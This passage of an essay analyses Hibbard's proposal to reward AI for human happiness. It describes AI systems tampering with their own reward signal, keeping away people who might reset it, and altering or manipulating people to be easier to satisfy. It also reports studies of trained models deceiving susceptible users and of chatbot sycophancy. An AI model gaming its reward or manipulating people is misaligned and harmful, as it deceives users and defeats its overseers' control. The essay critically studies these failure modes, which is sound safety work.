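This answers Yudkowsky's objection if the machine values human happiness and uses further rewards only to learn how to bring it about. It would then have no more reason to stop learning than a doctor has to stop reading medical journals. The objection still applies if the machine has come to value the particular things that earned reward in the past. Specifying the reward does not determine which of these the machine will value, as the CoinRun agents showed.

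Hibbard noted that another list member, Ben Goertzel, had the opposite worry, that the machine's values might drift as it changed itself. Hibbard conceded that nobody could prove the values would stay the same, but he compared the machine to a sane mother, who would never agree to a change in her brain that ended her love for her children.

The stability that preserves good values also preserves mistaken ones. A mother who believes that her children must never leave the house would refuse a pill to make her less protective. Yudkowsky asked how the design would recover if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted. Hibbard replied that getting what he wanted made him happy. He also called programmers' errors a major issue for any design, and said people should move slowly and carefully toward a machine that knows billions of humans well.

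Hibbard thought people would keep control of how the machine's goals evolved, because its values depend on human happiness. This is true of particular goals. If people grew tired of cities, the machine would help them move to the country. But if they decided that it should care about something besides happiness, it would have to judge that request by how happy granting it would make them.

### Wireheading

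Hibbard claims that the machine would refuse changes that "negatively affect" its values. This could mean changes that would lead to less human happiness or changes that would lead to less reward. These are usually the same changes, but they differ if the machine can alter the reward signal.

In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. Some pressed it thousands of times an hour. The term "wireheading" comes from such experiments and describes an agent that tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward.

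The reward signal in Hibbard's machine is a number. While the machine serves people, their happiness and its reward might both average 0.7. If it set the reward permanently to 1 and neglected them, their happiness might fall to 0.2. A machine that compares its own future rewards would tamper with the signal, since 1 is higher than 0.7. It would leave the signal alone if it instead used its present recognizer to judge how happy people would be in each predicted future, since their happiness would be 0.7 without tampering and 0.2 with it. Hibbard's early texts do not specify which comparison the machine makes, but the usual formula for reinforcement learning adds up rewards received, which favors tampering.

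*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts this in symbols. If *u*′(*s*) is the reward that a situation *s* should produce and *d* is whatever the agent has done to the signal, it receives

*d*(*u*′(*s*)).

An honest agent does not alter the signal, so *d*(*u*′(*s*)) = *u*′(*s*). An agent that fixes *d* at 1 receives the maximum value in every situation, even when everyone is miserable.

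Hard-wiring the recognizer stops later learning from changing it, but the machine could still play recordings of happy people to its own cameras, replace the chip that holds the recognizer, or change the recognizer's output after it leaves the chip. Hibbard's machine would have many opportunities to do this, because it would run on many servers and help to design their replacements.

A wireheading machine might be harmless. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests that such an agent may never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. Engineers might then find a machine that has stopped doing its job but is still receiving perfect scores. But a machine that did model its own hardware would have a reason to keep away anyone who might reset its score. It would protect itself as much as a selfish machine would, even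 though its designers had given it no interests of its own.

The interest that Hibbard offered as his safe example is also open to this kind of cheating. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined an agent with a "delusion box" that lets it replace its observations with any others it chooses. They argued that an agent rewarded for accurate predictions would use the box to show itself something easy to predict. For Hibbard's machine, accuracy is only a means to human happiness, so it would have no such reason to use the box as long as accuracy stayed subordinate. But his 2004 design rewarded the processes that build the simulation model for accuracy itself.

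Hibbard took the problem seriously once researchers had stated it mathematically. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he proposed that an agent score the state of the world instead of its incoming signal. The agent works out that state from its observations and its own actions. If it has put a screen in front of its camera, it can infer that the happy faces it sees are on the screen, and it gets no credit for them. This protects much better than hard-wiring because it removes the motive for tampering.

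Whether an agent avoids wireheading still depends on what it looks for in the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* points out that the reward signal is part of the world, so an agent that scores the world by that signal will still want to fix it at 1. An agent that learns what to value might also manipulate the evidence so that its values appear easier to satisfy. The paper reports Hibbard's comment that his functions differed in spirit from the ones it analyzes, but suggests that a similar argument against wireheading applies to both. To use his remedy, engineers would need a way to identify human happiness in a model of the world that the machine had built for itself.

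### Responsibility for the machine's happiness

Hibbard argued that people who build machines without the ability to pursue their own happiness have a duty to look after that happiness for them, because the builders denied them the ability.

Hibbard took the warning from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, in which Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature and abandons it. The creature says that misery made it a fiend, and it begs for a companion of its own kind. Hibbard's machine would not crave company, because he had deliberately left that craving out. But he held that its makers would still be responsible for its happiness if it were conscious, even if they fully understood the technology.

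Hibbard hoped the duty would be easy to meet. The Dalai Lama teaches that people become happy through compassion and a lack of ego, so a machine designed to have both might be happy by nature. But this teaching is about humans, who may feel relief when they stop worrying about themselves because they have selfish worries to lose. Hibbard himself pointed out that the machines would not have human natures, only the natures people gave them.

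Hibbard often calls rewards emotions, which suggests that the machine's reward is its happiness. If so, the machine would be happy when people are, but it would also share the unhappiness of billions of people without a break, and by 2006 he wanted it to give unhappiness extra weight. The kindest thing people could do for such a machine would be to fix its reward at 1, but it would then be no use to them.

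Neither the column nor the conference paper explains how people would find out if the machine were unhappy. People could not follow its thoughts, and it would have no motive to complain on its own behalf. If they took their responsibility seriously, learning that it was unhappy would distress them, so a machine rewarded for their happiness would have a reason to tell them it was fine.

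## Gaining reward by changing people

Even with a recognizer that never misjudged how satisfied a person was, Hibbard's machine could raise its reward either by improving people's lives or by altering people so that they were easier to satisfy. For years Hibbard thought that the right definition of happiness would keep the machine from altering people, but in 2012 he conceded that it would not.

### Better homes or easier people

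Suppose the residents of a town live in damp, crowded apartments, and their satisfaction with life averages 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The machine can rebuild the apartments, or it can change the residents' dispositions, perhaps with a drug in the water supply, so that damp and crowding no longer bother them.

| Plan | Satisfaction afterward | Gain per person | Cost per person | Gain per unit of cost |
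|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the apartments | 0.7 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Alter the residents | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

With 1,000 units to spend, the machine could rehouse 100 people and add 20 to the town's total satisfaction, or alter 1,000 people and add 500. Once it had altered them, it would have no reason to rebuild their apartments, because their scores could not go any higher.

A more accurate recognizer would not change this choice, because even one that made no errors would score the rehoused residents at 0.7 and the altered ones at 1.0. The machine would choose to rehouse the residents only if the recognizer underrated the altered ones by more than 0.3. An inaccurate recognizer might happen to do so, for instance if it had learned from few examples of contented people in damp rooms, but correcting that error would lead the machine to alter the residents instead.

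Unlike counterfeit faces, which earn reward because the recognizer makes a mistake, the residents are real people who really are satisfied, so the recognizer is correct.

The costs in the table are invented, but there is some evidence that temperament affects satisfaction more than circumstances do. In a 1996 study of twins born in Minnesota, the psychologists David Lykken and Auke Tellegen attributed about half of the differences in well-being to genes, and no more than about 3% each to income, education and marriage. The study probably understates the effect of better conditions, because living conditions vary much less in Minnesota than around the world, and later studies found that unemployment and disability can lower people's satisfaction for years. Still, a machine looking for higher scores would have good reason to study temperament.

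Changing someone's disposition isn't always wrong. A woman with severe depression may take a drug that lets her enjoy the job and friends she already has. But she asks for the drug and can stop taking it. A reward for satisfaction depends only on how much more satisfied she becomes, so the machine would earn the same reward by secretly putting the drug in her coffee.

Hibbard wanted machines to change people in some respects. In the 2005 essay, he expected them to reduce xenophobia, the fear and hatred of strangers, because it causes so much unhappiness. He also argued that someone who accepted new values on moving his mind into a machine would be the "same person" because he would start with all of his old behavior. By that test, someone whose values were changed overnight by a superintelligent machine would also be the same person. The two cases differ in consent, since people would have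 to agree to the new values before moving their minds, whereas Hibbard's reward did not require the superintelligent machine to get anyone's agreement.

### The drug and the pleasure centers

Yudkowsky raised a version of this objection in his May 2003 message about mannequins, writing that "euphoride", an imaginary drug, would also satisfy a machine rewarded for happy faces and voices. Hibbard replied that the machine's model of the world would associate drug addiction with unhappiness.

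A machine that forecasts people's long-term happiness would reject heroin, because users need larger and larger doses, feel terrible without them, and may lose their health and jobs. But it would reject heroin only because of these side effects, and a superintelligent machine could look for a drug that had none. If people took the new drug and stayed cheerful, healthy and employed for fifty years, the machine's forecasts would favor it.

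Powell put the objection more bluntly on the SL4 list in June 2006. He asked whether Hibbard had read *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel about a computer that follows Asimov's laws and acquires nearly unlimited power. Hibbard's machine, Powell wrote, would find people's pleasure centers and leave them on. Hibbard referred him to the 2005 essay and wrote, "There exists a form of happiness that is not drug-induced ecstasy." Powell read every paragraph of the essay that contained the word "happiness" and found nothing that addressed the problem.

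Hibbard was relying on a distinction between two traditions of research on well-being, described in a 2001 review by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci. The hedonic tradition studies pleasure and the absence of pain. The eudaimonic tradition, named after Aristotle's word for flourishing, studies whether people live meaningful lives and make full use of their abilities. A medical student on a night shift may be flourishing while getting little pleasure. A man on euphoride would have plenty of pleasure, but few people would describe him as flourishing.

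Hibbard concluded from this debate that the machine should serve long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure. He wrote that psychologists disagreed about the best definition of well-being, but "they are all looking for the causes of long-term life satisfaction." Ryan and Deci's review does not support this. It placed life satisfaction in the hedonic tradition, whose researchers usually measure it together with good and bad moods. Researchers in the eudaimonic tradition, such as Carol Ryff, instead measure things like autonomy, purpose and personal growth, partly because people can feel satisfied without having them. Hibbard used the idea of flourishing to answer Powell, but he designed his machine to pursue a kind of contentment.

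A reward for flourishing would have protected people better. If autonomy were part of the score, a machine would lower its score by drugging the water supply. However, engineers would have to define autonomy and decide how much it should count relative to comfort, and Hibbard chose happiness to avoid such a formula. Psychologists measure autonomy mainly by asking people whether they feel in charge of their lives, and a machine could alter that feeling too.

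### What life satisfaction leaves open

Powell answered that leaving the pleasure centers on *was* long-term life satisfaction. Then he added, "Or latch on the 'satisfaction centers', or whatever."

Hibbard replied with his list of the signs people use to recognize a satisfied life, such as activity, love and meaningful work. This excludes the bliss Powell had described, since a man who lies smiling in bed all day has none of those things. The change of target therefore narrows the problem, because the machine has to leave people with active lives.

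The machine could still change what people want, though. For example, a warehouse worker wants to become a music teacher and argues with his manager about his hours. The machine slightly reduces his ambition and makes him like routine more. He still plays football, loves his wife and talks with interest about the news, but he now finds the warehouse meaningful and judges his life to be excellent. He is satisfied by every measure on Hibbard's list, and he no longer wants to teach music. His friends would notice if he lay in bed smiling all day, but they might think he had simply settled down.

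The machine could also gain reward without brain surgery, by lowering people's expectations. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined how people adjust their wishes to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Amartya Sen warned that very poor people may report being fairly content because they have learned to expect little. Hibbard's machine would talk constantly with billions of people, so it could encourage this kind of resignation in them, and each person would think he had become more realistic.

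Hibbard asked Powell why a machine that understood people as well as Powell did would do something they clearly would not want. The machine would know that the warehouse worker did not want to be altered. But his objection would lower his score for perhaps a day, while the alteration would raise it for the rest of his life. He would also be glad of it afterward, because the machine would have altered him to be glad.

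Hibbard's plan to let the recognizer keep learning makes this worse. He wanted the machine to keep up with people who used technology to change themselves, but the machine could use the same technology to raise its reward. If it altered most of the warehouse's workers, and the recognizer then learned from them what a good life looks like, the workers would confirm that the machine had done well.

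### The admission

Hibbard encountered a technical form of the objection before he applied it to his own design. In his November 2011 paper on model-based utility functions, he summarized the researcher Daniel Dewey's argument that artificial agents will alter their environments to score well without doing what their designers intended. He also cited his own 2008 prescription, in which machines learn to recognize people's emotions, as earlier work on the subject, but did not mention that Dewey's argument applied to it.

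Ten months later, Hibbard (2012) published a short note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. He explained that the column was mainly about the politics of safe AI and described a technical solution only informally. He had repeated the solution in his 2004 and 2008 papers. The error, he wrote, was that the AI would maximize its reward "by modifying humans" so that it could more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. He called this a specific example of a general problem, which he attributed to Dewey's paper and to page 239 of a 2005 book by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter.

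Hibbard did not mention Yudkowsky's euphoride or Powell's pleasure centers. He may have thought that using life satisfaction dealt with both. But Powell's remark about "satisfaction centers" had already raised the error that Hibbard conceded six years later.

Hibbard ended the note by writing that his own admission made the argument about smiley faces "moot", though he still regarded Yudkowsky's claim about them as mistaken. This is reasonable if the only question is whether to build the 2001 machine, since one fatal flaw is enough to rule it out. It is less reasonable for anyone who wants to repair the design, because the two problems need separate fixes. The smiley-face argument concerns a recognizer that makes mistakes, and the 2012 admission concerns one that makes none.

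Hibbard (2015) repeated the admission in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, writing that his 2001 proposal might cause machines to alter humans "to increase their expressions of happiness". He called this another form of wireheading. In one of the book's drawings, a robot earns reward by helping a man, then operates on his brain so that it will be rewarded whether or not it helps him. This wording is weaker than that of the 2012 note, because a better recognizer could detect surgery that made the man smile without making him happy. The note describes a machine that actually gives people life satisfaction, so no recognizer of satisfaction would detect a problem.

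### Why reward and purpose come apart

Hutter's theory concerns AIXI, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power that learns about its surroundings and acts to get as much reward as possible. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter warned that sufficiently intelligent agents might get more reward by manipulating or threatening their human teachers. He thought any intelligence superior to ours could manipulate us, so the problem was not specific to AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) still lists manipulating or threatening a teacher among the ways such an agent might behave in society.

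If Hibbard's machine could recognize happiness perfectly, it would gain no reward by threatening people. A frightened teacher may press the reward button, but he isn't happy. The machine would still gain reward by manipulating him into contentment.

Hutter was more hopeful about agents that could tamper with their own reward. He thought they would probably resist, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term harm. That reasoning would not stop a machine of Hibbard's design from drugging people, because its reward would depend on their satisfaction and would not fall if the drug harmed them without making them less satisfied.

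Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) explains the general problem. Human goals do not appear in the total reward that a reinforcement learner tries to maximize. Designers connect the rewards to their goals by arranging the world so that the agent gets reward when it does what they want. But this arrangement is part of the world, so a powerful agent can change it. The agent will stop doing what people want when it finds a way to get more reward.

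*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares a rewarded AI to a bear that does a trick to get a fish from its keeper. A strong bear might take the bucket of fish instead, which corresponds to wireheading. A clever one might make the keeper so fond of it that he threw fish all day. In Hibbard's design, everyone is a keeper because the machine's reward depends on each person's satisfaction. People's dispositions are therefore part of the mechanism that determines the reward, and the machine can change them as it can any other part.

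Loosemore gave his essay the alternative title "The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip", after a machine that tries to make people happy by drugging them. If the machine confuses dopamine with happiness, it holds a false belief, and his charge of incoherence has some force. But the machine in the damp town has no false beliefs. It correctly predicts that the residents will object to being altered and will be satisfied afterward.

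Dewey proposed a different kind of agent, called a value learner. It treats what people want as an unknown fact about the world and uses their behavior as evidence. If *U* is one possible account of what people want, and *h* is a possible course of events, the agent scores *h* as

Σ *P*(*U* | *h*) *U*(*h*),

where the sum covers every account that the agent considers possible. Its reward signal no longer matters for its own sake. Drugging people would be a bit like forging a dead woman's will, which does not change what she wanted done with her house.

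The formula has a gap, however, because *h* includes evidence that the agent will help to create. Suppose it gives equal chances to two accounts. If people want freedom, the best it can achieve is 0.6, and if they want comfort, it can achieve 1.0. If it asks them and accepts the answer, it can expect

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.8.

If the agent first persuades everyone to ask for comfort and counts their answers as evidence, it can expect a reward of 1.0. To prevent this, designers need a rule under which the agent's actions cannot shift, on average, what it expects to conclude about people's wishes. Answers that the agent had produced by persuasion would then not count as evidence.

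In his 2012 paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard replaced his earlier design with an agent that judges possible futures by the values people hold now, rather than the values they would hold after it acts.

People's values also change for good reasons. In the 2015 book, Hibbard asked whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to run today's world, and concluded that the machine must update its picture of people's values from time to time. An agent that judged only by today's values might try to stop people from changing their minds, because people with new values would direct it differently. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), Hibbard agreed "wholeheartedly" with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning against using AI to engineer human preferences. He left open how people today would rate a future in which their values had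 changed. A devout mother might give a very low score to a future in which her grandchildren had lost their faith, even if nobody had manipulated them.

### Machines rewarded for approval

No one has built a machine rewarded for people's life satisfaction, but developers train chatbots partly on people's approval. A chatbot that earns approval by agreeing with people instead of helping them is sycophantic.

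In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on feedback from users simulated by another language model. The conversations included therapy-like chats, help with bookings and questions about politics. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings. One told a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through his working week.

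The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users easy to manipulate. The models learned to pick those users out and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. This makes the problem hard to find by testing. If an engineer tries such a model on 20 randomly chosen users, the chance that none of them is susceptible is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%.

Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some of the settings. In others the manipulation became subtler.

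The Williams experiment shows that a model trained on approval can learn to treat susceptible people differently. Hibbard's machine could do the same because it would know everyone well. But the researchers had decided in advance which users would reward bad advice, so the models exploited those weaknesses without creating them. A simulation that Carroll and three others published in 2022 is closer to Hibbard's error. They found that a recommendation system that learns to keep users engaged over a long period can learn to shift their tastes toward ones that are easier to satisfy. These users were also simulated, and the result depends on the researchers' assumptions about how tastes change.

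OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o, by contrast, had real users. Before its release, the update did well on the usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. OpenAI's measure of approval was accurate, in that people were pleased with the model.

In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. They also tested the effects of this flattery in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real quarrel from their lives with a chatbot. Those who had the flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers more highly,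 trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar with political opinions. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, people preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them. A short conversation with a chatbot that agreed made people more extreme and more certain in their opinions, while one that challenged them had the opposite effect.

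These experiments show that people like flattering conversations, which also change them. However, the researchers set up the chatbots to flatter in both experiments, so the results do not show that a chatbot would learn to flatter in order to change anyone. The changes were small shifts in opinion or intention that may have faded by the next week, whereas Hibbard's machine would have decades to influence the same person.

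In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as those in which Claude agreed that people were persecuting the user. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion.

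When users seemed to have acted on what Claude told them, their ratings fell below the average if the advice had led them to act against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. The pattern is tentative because the researchers could see only the conversations, used a language model to classify them, and had ratings only from users who chose to give them. But it fits the history of Hibbard's proposal well. A reward for long-term satisfaction would correct advice that people come to regret, as Hibbard expected, but not a change that leaves them content with the result.

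A thumbs-up for a chatbot records a moment's pleasure, whereas Hibbard wanted a reward that covered years. His machine could therefore be rewarded for settling a family quarrel that a chatbot trained on ratings might inflame. But a chatbot can alter people only by talking to them, and its developers can withdraw a bad version within days. Hibbard's machine might also have drugs and surgery, and nobody could easily withdraw it. OpenAI acted quickly partly because users complained that GPT-4o was flattering them. They would not have complained if a machine had first altered them to enjoy flattery.
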